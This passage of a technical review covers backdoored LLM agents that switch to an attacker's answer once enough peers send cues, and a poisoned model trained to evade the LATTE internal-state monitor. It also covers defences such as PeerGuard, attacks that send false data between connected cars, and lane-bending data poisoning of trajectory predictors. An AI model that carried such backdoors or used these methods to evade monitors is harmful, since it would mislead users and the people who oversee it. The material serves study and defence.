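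After ordinary fine-tuning on examples from both sides of the threshold, the backdoor often activated too early. With T at 3, the poisoned agents gave the attacker's answer in 24% to 73% of cases before the threshold, depending on the benchmark. Xiao and colleagues therefore added pairs of conversations that differ only in one peer's cue, and trained the model to prefer the normal reply in one and the attacker's reply in the other. They also trained the model so that its internal states were ordered by the number of cues. Together, these changes cut early activation to 1% or less.

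### Just below and just above the threshold

The main experiments used eight agents running Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small model. The agents discussed each question for three rounds and then voted. The attacker's answer was always "None". The table gives results for T = 3 on 100 questions from each of six benchmarks. Its last two columns show how often the poisoned agents gave the attacker's answer.

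| Benchmark | Team accuracy, no poisoned agents | Team accuracy, 3 poisoned | Team accuracy, 4 poisoned | Attacker's answer, 3 poisoned | Attacker's answer, 4 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 76% | 76% | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73% | 72% | 0% | 1% | 96% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 84% | 83% | 0% | 1% | 95% |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 91% | 91% | 1% | 0% | 98% |
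| OpenBookQA (science) | 88% | 85% | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 71% | 70% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The switch is sharp, but the attacker has less control of the team than the fall to zero accuracy suggests. Four of the eight agents are poisoned, and four identical votes are enough to tie with four honest agents. In a smaller test with 20 questions per benchmark, the attacker's answer won the vote outright 85% of the time on CommonsenseQA and 65% on MMLU, but only 15% on GSM8K, where 70% of votes ended in a tie.

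Results at lower thresholds are better evidence that poisoned agents influence honest ones. With a threshold of T = 1, adding a second poisoned agent activated the backdoor, and accuracy averaged over the six benchmarks fell from 79.8% to 55.0%. Two poisoned agents can't outvote six honest ones, so some honest agents must have changed their answers. In a longer test with 16 agents and ten rounds, honest agents gave the attacker's answer 63% of the time on CommonsenseQA but never on GSM8K.

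Adding a poisoned agent also adds a harmful vote, so it is hard to separate the effect of the cues from that of the extra agent. Xiao and colleagues therefore kept four poisoned agents in the team and changed only how many cues those agents could see. On three benchmarks, the attacker's answer never won with fewer than three visible cues and began to win with three.

They also moved four cues into a single agent's message. The poisoned agents then never gave the attacker's answer, whereas they gave it 91% to 100% of the time when three peers supplied one cue each. So the model doesn't simply count cues. The experiment doesn't rule out that it counts messages containing a cue, regardless of who sent them.

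Other models learned the threshold less well. The next table shows averages over the six benchmarks, with 20 questions from each.

| Model | Attacker's answer below the threshold | Attacker's answer above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 48% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 17% | 84% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15% | 74% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 32% | 69% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 41% | 38% |

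Gemma did not learn a usable threshold, since it gave the attacker's answer about equally often above and below it. On tool-use tasks, crossing the threshold raised poisoned agents' use of the attacker's chosen tool from 5% to 75% on the InjecAgent benchmark, but only from 3% to 34% on the AgentDojo benchmark.

### Three defences and what they were tested on

There are still few defences designed for backdoors in language-model agents, according to the survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026). Fernandez Arias and colleagues trained a classifier to detect Collaborative Shadows while the agents are still working. In *PeerGuard*, Fan and Li (2025) had agents check each other's reasoning. Xiao and colleagues proposed LATTE, which looks for unusual changes in a model's internal state.

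| Defence | Attack in the test | Detection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning classifier | Rebuilt Collaborative Shadows | 99.5% of successful attacks | 1.1% of runs without fragments |
| PeerGuard | A trigger word, planted through the prompt | 77–97% of triggered questions | Up to 8.4% of ordinary questions |
| LATTE | Threshold backdoor, T = 3, four poisoned agents | 100% of poisoned agents, on average | 0–10% of honest agents, on three benchmarks |

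These rates aren't directly comparable, because they count runs, questions and agents respectively. Each defence also faced a different attack.

### Fragments that look out of place

The early-warning classifier reads the team's tool outputs as they arrive. It typically raised an alarm twelve steps before the end of a run, early enough to stop the team before the program is assembled. The warning helps only if the defender can block the component that collects the fragments.

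The false-alarm rate of 1.1% excludes failed attacks, in which the agents received fragments but the program never ran. With these included, the classifier flagged 27.6% of runs labelled safe. This implies it flagged about 80% of the failed attacks, which a defender would probably want to know about anyway.

Encrypted text looks random and makes a tool's output longer, so the fragments are easy to notice. A simpler detector given only the latest tool output did about as well as the one given the whole run so far. The attack is therefore easy to notice in one agent's records, even though it is hard to understand from them alone.

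To test how much this depends on the encryption, Fernandez Arias and colleagues replaced the fragments in their logs with ordinary English words and retrained the detectors. At a false-alarm rate of about 1%, the detector that read the whole run caught 65.2% of successful attacks. When they also withheld output lengths, it caught 44.4%, and the detector that saw only the latest output caught 30.4%. They did not rerun the agents with the new text, so it's unclear whether readable fragments would have distracted the agents.

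The classifier must also be trained on examples of the attack, and it may not work with unfamiliar tools. A version trained on runs with online services caught none of the successful attacks on the database team at its normal cut-off. General-purpose monitors also did badly. AgentDoG, a model trained to spot unsafe agent behaviour, flagged 91.8% of all runs. Qwen2.5 7B, which was prompted to judge the runs but had no special training, caught only 1.2% of the successful attacks. These monitors look for bad behaviour, and the agents' own behaviour is normal.

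### Checking a peer's reasoning

PeerGuard relies on a mismatch between a poisoned agent's reasoning and its answer. Each agent writes out its reasoning step by step before choosing an answer, and its peers then check whether the reasoning supports the choice. In one example, an agent was asked which force keeps the planets in orbit. It explained that the force was gravity but chose "electrical", and its peer pointed out the contradiction.

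Fan and Li tested the PeerGuard defence on pairs of agents running GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B. Hidden instructions told a poisoned agent to choose option C whenever a meaningless word appeared in a multiple-choice question. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 92% to 99% of the time. PeerGuard detected 77% to 97% of the triggered answers, and did about as well when both agents were poisoned as when only one was. Agents that were only asked to think step by step before checking each other detected 39% to 77%.

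This attack may be easier to catch than a trained backdoor, because the hidden instructions changed the agent's answer but not its reasoning. An attacker who trains the model can change both. For the tool tasks, Xiao and colleagues trained their model on complete replies, in which the reasoning could change along with the harmful action. PeerGuard might find no contradiction in such a reply, and with half the team poisoned, many of the checkers could be unreliable too. PeerGuard would also have little to detect in Collaborative Shadows, because the agents' reasoning and answers agree. Neither attack has been tested against PeerGuard.

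### Monitoring changes in internal state

As a language model reads text, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. LATTE takes an agent's hidden state just before the agent replies and subtracts the agent's hidden state from the previous round. The difference reflects how the agent responded to its peers' latest messages.

The defender first records such changes in 100 clean conversations and finds the eight directions in which they vary most. This resembles the safe subspace that Bharti and colleagues used to filter observations, but LATTE uses it to raise an alarm. If v is a new change, after rescaling, and the columns of U are the eight directions, the score is

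$$s(v)=\frac{\lVert v-UU^{\top}v\rVert}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The numerator is the length of the part of v that lies outside the clean directions. With only one clean direction, for example, a change of 4 along it and 3 at right angles to it has a total length of 5, so it scores 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6. Swapping the two lengths raises the score to 0.8. The main configuration sets the cut-off at the 99.9th percentile of the clean changes' scores.

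The first time an agent exceeds the cut-off, LATTE withholds that agent's reply from the others but still counts its vote. If the agent exceeds the cut-off again in the next round, LATTE removes it from the discussion and the vote.

With four poisoned agents and T = 3, LATTE restored team accuracy to 69% to 90%, within four points of a clean team on every benchmark. It wrongly removed 10% of honest agents on CommonsenseQA, 0.5% on GSM8K and none on MMLU. In teams without poisoned agents, it withheld 4.4% of correct replies, but final accuracy did not change. It was less reliable on the tool tasks, where it flagged 66% of poisoned agents on InjecAgent and 53% on AgentDojo, and 8% to 9% of honest ones.

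LATTE seems to detect the poisoned model rather than the moment the backdoor activates. In a test on three benchmarks, it flagged every change in the poisoned model's state, whether the model had received few cues or many, and none in the clean model's. This gives the defender a useful warning before any harm occurs, but LATTE might also flag a harmless model that had been trained differently. When Xiao and colleagues tried it on a clean model from a separate training run, it removed 2.3% of agents. Calibrating it on two other clean models instead of one reduced this to 0.5%.

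Detection also depended on how the attacker trained the model. A backdoor trained without the matched pairs often activated too early, but LATTE removed only 65% of the agents carrying it on CommonsenseQA and 31% on GSM8K. An attacker who accepts a less precise threshold might therefore be harder to stop.

Xiao and colleagues also tried to train a poisoned model that would keep its LATTE score low. The model stopped giving the attacker's answer, so they treat the attempt as a failed attack and not as proof that LATTE is robust. But without a defence, team accuracy was 65% with three of these agents and 5% with four, so the model may still have harmed the team in another way. With LATTE, accuracy stayed at 80% or higher. They tried only two settings on one benchmark, and an attacker with more time might do better.

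LATTE also requires access to the models' hidden states, which developers don't have when they use models through an online service. They could still use PeerGuard, because it needs only the agents' text.

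## False data sent between cooperating vehicles

Connected cars can share sensor data so that each can detect road users hidden behind a truck or a building. A compromised car can send false data to the others. In one set of simulated tests, a single compromised car cut the accuracy of another car's detector from 91% to 37% or less. Nearly all published attacks of this kind alter the messages of a model that has already been trained, so they aren't backdoors. But as with a backdoored teammate, the group has to find the compromised member without knowing how many of the others are honest.

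### What the cars share

This kind of sharing is called collaborative perception. Each car scans its surroundings, usually with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. A neural network called an encoder turns the points into a feature map, a top-down grid of the surroundings with a list of numbers for each cell. A decoder then turns the map into boxes around the detected road users.

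Cars can share raw points, feature maps or finished boxes. Most research uses feature maps, because raw points need a lot of bandwidth and combining finished boxes gives noisier results. According to *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023), an attacker who controls a participating car can alter whichever kind of data the car sends. The attacker also knows the model's parameters, because the compromised car has its own copy.

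### How a false map hides or invents a car

Suppose a parked van partly hides a car from a vehicle that receives feature maps from two other vehicles. In this simplified example, each map cell holds one number, the receiving vehicle averages the two maps with its own, and the decoder reports a car wherever the average exceeds 0.5.

| Cell | Receiving vehicle | Honest sender | Compromised sender | Average | Car reported? |
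|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hidden car, true data | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.70 | Yes |
| Half-hidden car, false data | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 | No |
| Empty road, true data | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | No |
| Empty road, false data | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.57 | Yes |

Real maps are much larger. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *CP-Guard+*, use 32 × 32 cells with 256 numbers each, so an attacker can make small changes to many numbers instead of a large change to one. To find the most damaging changes, the attacker solves

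$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(D(A(F_0,\dots,F_m+\delta,\dots)),\,Y\big)\quad\text{while}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert\le\Delta$$

F₀ is the receiving car's map, Fₘ is the compromised car's map, and δ is the change the attacker adds to Fₘ. The function A combines the maps, D decodes the result, and L measures how far the detected boxes are from the true ones, Y. Δ limits the size of δ. With a copy of the model, the attacker can calculate which way to move each number in the map to increase the error, move it slightly, and repeat this 10 or 15 times. PGD and BIM are standard attacks that work this way, with PGD starting from a random change and BIM from the unaltered map. The attacker has to repeat the calculation for every frame, whereas a backdoor attacker does most of the work before deployment.

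Researchers score each box a detector draws by dividing the area it shares with the true box by the total area the two boxes cover. If both boxes are 4 metres long and 2 metres wide, and one is a metre further forward, they share 6 square metres out of 10 and score 0.6. The detection counts as correct at a cut-off of 0.5 but as a miss at 0.7. Average precision (AP) combines the fraction of real objects the detector finds with the fraction of its boxes that are correct, across all confidence levels. The AP figures below are percentages at the 0.5 cut-off unless stated otherwise.

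### False data where the receiving car needs help

To save bandwidth, the Where2comm system sends only the cells most likely to be useful, based on the sender's confidence and on what the receiving car has requested. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GLST*, point out that this can help an attacker, because the system gives priority to false data in those cells. They tested three attacks on Where2comm with OPV2V, a dataset of simulated traffic with two to seven connected cars in each frame.

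| Attack by one car | AP | False detections per frame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 0.87 |
| PGD | 4% | 29.81 |
| BIM | Almost 0% | 321.22 |
| Pretend Benign | 37% | 2.65 |

PGD and BIM do the most damage, but they are easy to notice because the receiving car suddenly detects 30 or 300 nonexistent objects. *Pretend Benign*, the 2025 paper that introduced the last attack, addresses this weakness. The attack largely preserves objects that the car detects clearly. It lowers the confidence of uncertain detections of real objects so that they disappear, and raises the confidence where the car has little evidence either way to create false objects.

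An attacker can also change the reported positions of real objects instead of adding or removing objects. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026) describes an attack that alters these positions over a series of frames, timed to provoke unsafe driving. Since forecasting models use past positions, such an attack could also cause errors in a vehicle's predicted path.

### No published backdoor in a shared perception model

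None of these attacks interferes with training, so they are all evasion attacks. The abstract of *Pretend Benign* calls communication between cars a "wide-open backdoor", but the phrase there only means an unguarded way in.

There appears to be no published experiment that poisons the training of a shared perception model, or of a model that jointly detects road users and forecasts their movement. The survey *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes poisoning and backdoors as threats to connected cars' vision systems in general. Researchers have planted backdoors in detectors for single cars, using a sticker or reflective material on another vehicle as the trigger.

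A backdoor in a shared model might be harder to catch than a false message. If all the cars use the same poisoned encoder, several honest cars whose sensors pick up the trigger could make the same mistake, and their maps would agree. The defences described below look for disagreement between cars, so they might miss the mistake. Attackers could try to plant such a backdoor by altering the training scenes or, if the cars train the model together, by sending poisoned updates.

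### Checking senders against the receiving car

Most defences compare what the senders report with what the receiving car detects on its own. ROBOSAC (2023) combines the receiving car's data with data from random subsets of senders until it finds a subset whose result agrees with the car's own. Hu, Tao and colleagues (2024) object in *CP-Guard* that this method requires knowing the proportion of attackers in advance.

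CP-Guard instead divides the senders into two halves and checks each half. It accepts a half that agrees with the receiving car and divides one that doesn't, until it has isolated the attackers. This saves time only when there are few attackers. With eight senders and one attacker, it takes six checks: two groups of four, two pairs, and two single cars. If four of the eight are attackers, one in each pair, it takes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 checks, compared with eight for checking every sender individually.

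A more basic problem with these comparisons is that a sender is most useful when it detects something the receiving vehicle can't, which is also when the two disagree most. In the example with the half-hidden car, the honest sender's value differs from the receiving vehicle's by 0.5, while the attacker's false value differs by only 0.3. A simple limit on the difference at that cell would therefore exclude the honest sender first.

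*Adversarial Trust Poisoning in Vehicular Collaborative Perception* (2026) describes an attack that exploits this problem. The attacker uses physical means to make an honest car perceive the scene differently from the others, so that the defence flags and excludes that car. The attacker doesn't need to compromise a car or send any data, but does need detailed knowledge of the perception model and the defence, including its thresholds, to prepare the attack.

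### Detecting attackers from their feature maps

CP-Guard+ avoids decoding a separate result for each group of senders. It subtracts each sender's map from the receiving car's map, after aligning the two, and gives the difference to a neural network that classifies the sender as honest or malicious:

$$F^{\text{res}}_{j}=F_0-F_j$$

Subtracting one map from the other removes much of the background that both cars detect. The classifier can then learn what kinds of difference an attack produces, rather than relying only on how large the difference is. An extra term in the training loss groups the honest examples together and separates them from the malicious ones. Hu and colleagues found that the classifier caught 97.4% of attackers when given the difference between the maps, but only 62.0% when given both maps side by side.

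Training the classifier required examples of malicious feature maps, and no existing dataset had any. Hu and colleagues therefore built CP-GuardBench from V2X-Sim, a dataset of simulated traffic:

1. They trained a lidar detector that averages the cars' feature maps, and kept its encoder to produce maps.
2. They sampled 9,000 frames and attacked some of the maps, choosing at random from PGD, BIM, random noise and two other attacks.
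3. They labelled the maps and saved 42,200 examples, using 80% for training and 10% each for validation and testing.

On average, 18% of the cars in a group were attackers, so the benchmark mostly tests groups where honest cars are a clear majority.

When attackers changed maps by up to Δ = 0.25, CP-Guard+ classified 99.4% of all maps correctly and wrongly flagged about 0.1% of honest ones. With smaller changes of up to Δ = 0.10, overall accuracy was still 96.3%, but the classifier caught only 56.8% of attacks by FGSM, a method that changes the map in a single step, and 55.6% of random-noise attacks. Both accuracy figures are high partly because most of the test maps were honest. The published rates imply that about a fifth were malicious, so a detector that trusted every sender would have been right about 80% of the time.

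To test the classifier on unfamiliar attacks, Hu and colleagues left one attack type at a time out of its training. At Δ = 0.10, the classifier trained without FGSM attacks caught only 28.6% of them. At Δ = 0.25, the paper's figures for each omitted attack are identical to those from the classifier trained on all five, although the reported averages differ. This looks like a copying error, so the results at Δ = 0.25 are not good evidence that the method generalises.

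The next table shows how well the defences restored detection on V2X-Sim under PGD attacks with Δ = 0.25. MADE, a 2024 defence, tests each sender individually. Without an attack, AP was 79.9% at the 0.5 cut-off and 78.4% at the stricter 0.7.

| Defence | AP, 1 attacker | AP at 0.7, 1 attacker | AP, 2 attackers | AP at 0.7, 2 attackers | Median frames per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7% | 28.5% | 12.7% | 12.4% | Not given |
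| ROBOSAC | 62.1% | 42.9% | 59.0% | 40.0% | 20.8 |
| MADE | 64.6% | 45.2% | 62.5% | 43.5% | 56.9 |
| CP-Guard+ | 72.9% | 71.5% | 69.5% | 67.9% | 70.4 |

CP-Guard+ was the most accurate and the fastest in this test, although the researchers ran it on a server with four graphics cards, not on a car's computer. But against a stronger attack, C&W with Δ = 0.5, MADE had a higher AP than CP-Guard+, 64.7% compared with 60.6%.

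The gap at the 0.7 cut-off is also suspiciously large. ROBOSAC and MADE lose about 20 points when the cut-off rises from 0.5 to 0.7, but the detector with no defence loses less than two. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) also tested ROBOSAC on V2X-Sim with averaged maps in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, and it lost only about three points, from 66.2% to 63.1%. The older defences may have run with a different detector or different settings in the CP-Guard+ comparison, which would exaggerate CP-Guard+'s advantage.

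Several of the same researchers later criticised the approach in *CP-uniGuard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2025), arguing that malicious training examples are hard to collect in practice and that attackers can invent methods the classifier has never encountered. They return to checking groups of senders, with a threshold that adjusts to changing conditions. The CP-Guard+ tests did not include an attacker who knows about the classifier and tries to evade it. An attacker who could poison the classifier's training data might also teach it to accept a particular pattern, though nobody seems to have tested this.

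### Several attackers who resemble each other

Some defences compare the senders with each other as well as with the receiving car. *From Threat to Trust* (Wang, Muller and colleagues, 2025) proposes LUCIA, which gives less weight to cars whose maps differ greatly from the others. This works against one attacker but can fail against several.

For example, if each map were a single number, the receiving car might have 0, two honest senders 1 each, and an attacker 5. The attacker's average distance from the others is (5 + 4 + 4) ÷ 3, or 4.3, while each honest sender's is 1.7, so the attacker stands out. With one honest sender at 1 and three attackers at 5, each attacker's average distance is (5 + 4 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4, or 2.25, while the honest sender's is (1 + 4 + 4 + 4) ÷ 4, or 3.25, so the honest sender looks like the outlier.

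The attackers don't have to coordinate for this to happen. In He and colleagues' tests, each attacker calculated its changes separately, though all targeted the same receiving car with the same objective. With two attackers, LUCIA gave honest cars an average trust score of 0.68 and attackers 0.62, too close to separate them reliably.

GLST, the defence He and colleagues propose, combines three scores:

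$$t_i=0.3\,t_i^{\text{global}}+0.5\,t_i^{\text{local}}+0.2\,t_i^{\text{struct}}$$

The global score, like LUCIA's, depends on a map's distance from all the others. The local score covers only cells where the receiving car is uncertain but its own map shows strong activity. It compares each sender's map with a weighted average of the maps or, in groups of up to three cars, with the receiving car's map. The structural score measures how closely the sender's pattern across those cells resembles the receiving car's. GLST then reduces the influence of cars with low total scores without excluding them. With two attackers, the average trust score was 0.32 for honest cars and 0.02 for attackers.

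The table shows AP on OPV2V under the Pretend Benign attack. Without an attack, it was 91%.

| Defence | 1 attacker | 2 attackers | 3 attackers | 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 22% | 17% | 9% |
| ROBOSAC | 49% | 75% | 66% | 50% |
| LUCIA | 85% | 25% | 13% | 11% |
| GLST | 82% | 79% | 67% | 67% |

LUCIA was the best defence against one attacker but nearly useless against two. GLST remained much more effective, but it beat ROBOSAC by only one point with three attackers, and the two tied at 68% with four PGD attackers. He and colleagues don't explain why ROBOSAC did so much worse against one Pretend Benign attacker than against two.

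The study also doesn't report how well the receiving car detects objects alone, so it isn't clear whether GLST helps a car surrounded by four attackers more than ignoring every message would. GLST also assumes that the receiving car's own map is sound, and the attackers in the study didn't adapt to GLST's scores.

### When the receiving car may be compromised too

Yu and colleagues drop the assumption that the receiving car's own data is reliable, since an attacker could interfere with its lidar from outside. Their defence, PRBI, uses the previous frame as its reference. Traffic changes little from one frame to the next, so most boxes should reappear in almost the same place. If M boxes match between two frames, the similarity is

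$$J=\frac{M}{|D_t|+|D_{t-1}|-M}$$

where |D_t| and |D_{t−1}| are the numbers of boxes in the two frames. With ten boxes in each frame and nine matches, the similarity is 9 ÷ 11, or 0.82. With four matches it is 4 ÷ 16, or 0.25. In tests, it averaged about 0.8 in ordinary driving and rarely exceeded 0.3 under attack.

When the similarity drops, PRBI divides all the cars, including the receiving one, into two groups and compares each group's result with the last reliable frame. If the division is random, each attacker has a 50% chance of being in a given group, so a group contains none of the k attackers with a probability of about 1 in 2ᵏ. PRBI reverses this to estimate the number of attackers from η, the share of checks that cars pass:

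$$k\approx\log_2\frac{1}{\eta}$$

If a quarter of the groups pass, there are probably two attackers. PRBI keeps a record for each car and, in later frames, groups the most suspicious cars together. It excludes any car that has never been in a group that passed.

With five cars, PRBI averaged 2.5 checks per frame, compared with 6.7 for CP-Guard's method and 7.1 for ROBOSAC. It found every attacker within about two to four frames on average, even when four of the five cars were malicious. With two attackers, it wrongly flagged 6% of honest cars. Finding every attacker took about 100 frames with 15 cars and up to 500 with 20.

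The following AP figures are for V2X-Sim with two attackers among five cars. The cars combined their maps with V2VNet, a learned method.

| Attack | No defence | PRBI |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 17.0% | 68.9% |
| BIM | 13.5% | 68.8% |
| C&W | 10.7% | 71.9% |

Without an attack, the five cars together reached a precision of 80.7%, and a single car reached 56.4%. Averaged over the attacks, PRBI scored 69.9%, so collaboration was still better than driving alone. The GLST study did not make this comparison. CP-Guard's method scored 68.4%, so PRBI's main advantage over it is speed. The paper's tables show that PRBI recovers between 79.4% and 86.9% of the precision lost to an attack, but its abstract wrongly presents these figures as shares of the precision before the attack.

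The same study and *CP-Guard+* both report results for PGD attacks by two cars on V2X-Sim with averaged maps, so the two defenses can be roughly compared. PRBI raised AP from 16.5% to 65.4%, and CP-Guard+ from 12.7% to 69.5%. CP-Guard+ did slightly better, but it needed malicious examples for training and a trustworthy receiving car. The attack settings may also have differed.

PRBI still requires some trust, because it assumes that the first frame is correct and that at least one car is honest. The AP results come from groups in which three of the five cars were honest. With four attackers, PRBI can still identify them, but excluding them leaves only one car's view, so the benefit of collaboration is lost.

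An attacker might also evade the comparison between frames by moving a real car's box a few centimetres per frame. Each frame would then closely match the last, and the false position could become part of the reference. Yu and colleagues tested attacks that cause a sudden drop in similarity, but not gradual ones.

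## Trajectory prediction poisoned through altered road layouts

An attacker can make a car mispredict other drivers' paths without sending it any messages, by poisoning its prediction model's training data. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues published such an attack in 2024 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. The trigger is an unusual path driven by a nearby car. In the poisoned scenes, the attacker bends the lanes on the map so that a harmful future path looks like normal driving on a winding road. With 5% of the training scenes poisoned, the attack succeeded in 91% of triggered scenes against HiVT, the most accurate of the four models in the Argoverse tests. However, the success measure also counts errors unrelated to the trigger, and some of the published figures contradict each other.

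### An earlier version with several cars

*IMPOSITION* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023), the first version of the preprint, uses a combination of movements by several cars as the trigger. Each movement looks normal, but the combination is rare. In one illustration, the trigger makes the self-driving car's model predict that the car in front will brake hard, and in another, that the car on the right will suddenly change lanes. Either false prediction could make the self-driving car brake sharply for no reason.

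Real cars must be able to perform the trigger without driving dangerously, and ordinary traffic must rarely produce it by accident. Rare movements tend to be unsafe, so the attack works in two stages. It first searches for the physically possible movements that most disturb a surrogate model's forecasts, even if they are unsafe. It then adjusts those movements to make them safe while trying to preserve their effect.

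*IMPOSITION* also includes triggers that, like Messaoud and colleagues' manoeuvres, are designed by hand. In one of these triggers, several cars copy the self-driving car's behaviour. In another, the cars' recorded paths have gaps, and each remaining segment follows a set pattern.

*IMPOSITION* assumes an attacker who contaminates a dataset and distributes it to the victim. Its abstract is therefore misleading when it claims that the attack needs no direct poisoning of the training data. The claim seems to mean only that the attacker adds realistic traffic instead of an artificial pattern.

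The second version, from November 2023, has the title of the CVPR paper and hides the trigger differently. It normally uses one attacking car instead of several, and the attacker optimises the lane shapes in the poisoned scenes instead of the cars' movements.

### A past path that a car could drive

To create the trigger, the attacker takes a recorded scene and alters the past positions of a car near the self-driving one. To keep the altered path drivable, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues constrain it with the kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. The model takes the car's current state and its controls, and calculates the next state. In a common form,

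$$\begin{aligned} p_{t+1}&=p_t+v_t\cos\varphi_t\,\Delta t &\qquad \varphi_{t+1}&=\varphi_t+v_t\,\kappa_t\,\Delta t\\ q_{t+1}&=q_t+v_t\sin\varphi_t\,\Delta t &\qquad v_{t+1}&=v_t+a_t\,\Delta t \end{aligned}$$

where (p, q) is the car's position, φ its heading, v its speed, a its acceleration and κ the curvature of its turn, which is 1 divided by the turning radius.

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and the dataset records its position every 0.1 seconds. If its tightest turn at that speed has a radius of 20 metres, its heading can change by at most 10 × 0.1 ÷ 20 = 0.05 radians per step, or about three degrees. With that change in heading, it moves about 5 centimetres sideways over the next metre, which it covers in one step. An altered path that jumps half a metre sideways between two recordings would therefore violate the constraint, but a gradual weave would not. In a supplement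 to their paper, Pourkeshavarz and colleagues say they also control the length of the trigger and clip it to keep it close to normal driving.

### Lanes that match the false future

In most of the attacks described so far, the poisoned samples contain the trigger, so someone who inspects the data could find it. They could also notice a false future path. If the attacker replaces a car's recorded future with a swerve where the lanes run straight, the car appears to leave the road for no reason.

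Bending the lanes removes the second clue, because the swerve now follows the road. The attacker shifts each lane point sideways by an amount that depends on d, its distance ahead:

$$f(d)=\gamma_1\big(1-\cos(2\pi\gamma_2 d)\big)$$

Points behind the starting position don't move. The number γ₁ controls how far the lane shifts, and γ₂ controls how quickly it turns. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues found that γ₁ = 5.75 and γ₂ = 0.015 worked best. If distances are in metres, the lane shifts by 2.4 metres at 10 metres ahead, 7.5 metres at 20 and 11.5 metres at 33, and curves back to its original line at 67. The tightest part of the bend has a radius of about 20 metres. A car taking it at 10 metres per second would accelerate sideways at about 0.5 g, which is hard but possible.

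In the paper's algorithm, a poisoned scene combines the cars' original past paths, the bent lanes and the harmful future, but not the trigger. Other parts of the paper are inconsistent with this. One formula pairs the bent lanes with the original future, which would make the car ignore the bend and drive off the road. The supplement discusses smoothing the training data as though it contained the trigger. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) also describes the attack as poisoning the training data with adversarial paths. The algorithm's version best fits the purpose of the disguise, and it is consistent with the paper's defence section, which describes the trigger as not directly observable in the dataset.

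Bent lanes may be easier to detect than the paper suggests. Datasets often contain several scenes from the same stretch of road, and a defender could compare the maps from those scenes with each other or with an original copy. A lane that moves by 11 metres between two recordings would stand out. None of the defences in the study compares maps in this way.

### Making clean-looking scenes teach the trigger

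The attacker still has to make the model respond to a path that it never encounters in training. Let x be the past paths in a scene and x′ the same paths with the trigger added, ℓ the original lanes and γ(ℓ) the bent ones, y the recorded future and y′ the harmful one. The attacker looks for the lane changes that solve

$$\min_{\gamma}\;\sum_i L\big(F_{\theta(\gamma)}(x'_i,\ell_i),\,y'_i\big)$$

where the parameters θ(γ) are the result of ordinary training on the poisoned dataset:

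$$\theta(\gamma)=\arg\min_\theta\Big[\sum_{\text{poisoned}}L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\gamma(\ell_i)),\,y'_i\big)+\sum_{\text{clean}}L\big(F_\theta(x_i,\ell_i),\,y_i\big)\Big]$$

This is a two-level optimisation, because one minimisation contains another. The attacker's formula uses normal lanes with the trigger present, as on the road after deployment, while the victim's uses bent lanes without the trigger. To solve it exactly, the attacker would have to train a new model after every small adjustment to the lanes, which would take far too long.

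The attack uses a shortcut based on gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers that gives, for each parameter of the model, how much the loss changes when that parameter changes. Training moves the parameters in the direction opposite to the gradient. If the poisoned scenes produce a gradient in the same direction as triggered scenes would, then a training step on the poisoned scenes changes the model in much the same way as a step on triggered ones. The attacker therefore minimises the mismatch between the two directions:

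$$A=1-\frac{g_{\text{train}}\cdot g_{\text{attack}}}{\lVert g_{\text{train}}\rVert\,\lVert g_{\text{attack}}\rVert}$$

Here g_train is the average gradient on scenes with bent lanes, and g_attack is the average gradient on scenes with the trigger, normal lanes and the harmful future. A is 0 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

For example, suppose a model has only two parameters and the triggered scenes give a gradient of (3, 4). If another scene gives (4, −3), the dot product is 3 × 4 − 4 × 3 = 0, so A is 1 and training on this scene doesn't help the attacker. If bending the lanes changes the scene's gradient to (4, 3), the dot product becomes 24. Both gradients have a length of 5, so A falls to 1 − 24 ÷ 25 = 0.04, and training on the scene moves the parameters almost exactly as the attacker wants.

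The whole procedure runs on a surrogate model:

1. Train the surrogate on clean data, choose the scenes to poison, and give their lanes random initial changes.
2. Calculate A and adjust the lanes slightly to reduce it.
3. Repeat the previous step, and retrain the surrogate on the poisoned dataset at regular intervals.

The retraining matters because gradients depend on the model's parameters, which change as the victim trains. The experiments used 250 adjustments and apparently four rounds of retraining, one every 50 adjustments. It isn't clear how much the lanes change during this process, since the paper also gives fixed values for γ₁ and γ₂.

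A measures the direction of a gradient but not its size, and a small gradient in the right direction has little effect on the model. The attacker therefore poisons the scenes with the largest gradients. At a poisoning rate of 5%, choosing scenes this way rather than at random raised the attack's success rate from 86.1% to 91.1% against HiVT and from 70.7% to 89.2% against another model, LaneGCN.

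A car that follows a bend in the road is a good training example, so it is surprising that such scenes can create a backdoor. The study lacks a useful control, a model trained on the same number of scenes with randomly bent lanes. If that model failed on triggered scenes nearly as often as the poisoned model, gradient alignment would explain little of the attack's success.

### How tCA and tASR work

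Pourkeshavarz and colleagues adapted clean accuracy and attack success rate to trajectory prediction, calling the new metrics tCA and tASR. Both compare the backdoored model's error, e_b, with a clean model's error, e_c, on the same scene. The error can be ADE or FDE.

$$\text{tCA}=\text{share of scenes without the trigger where } e_b-e_c<0.5\text{ m}$$

$$\text{tASR}=\text{share of scenes with the trigger where } e_b-e_c>1\text{ m}$$

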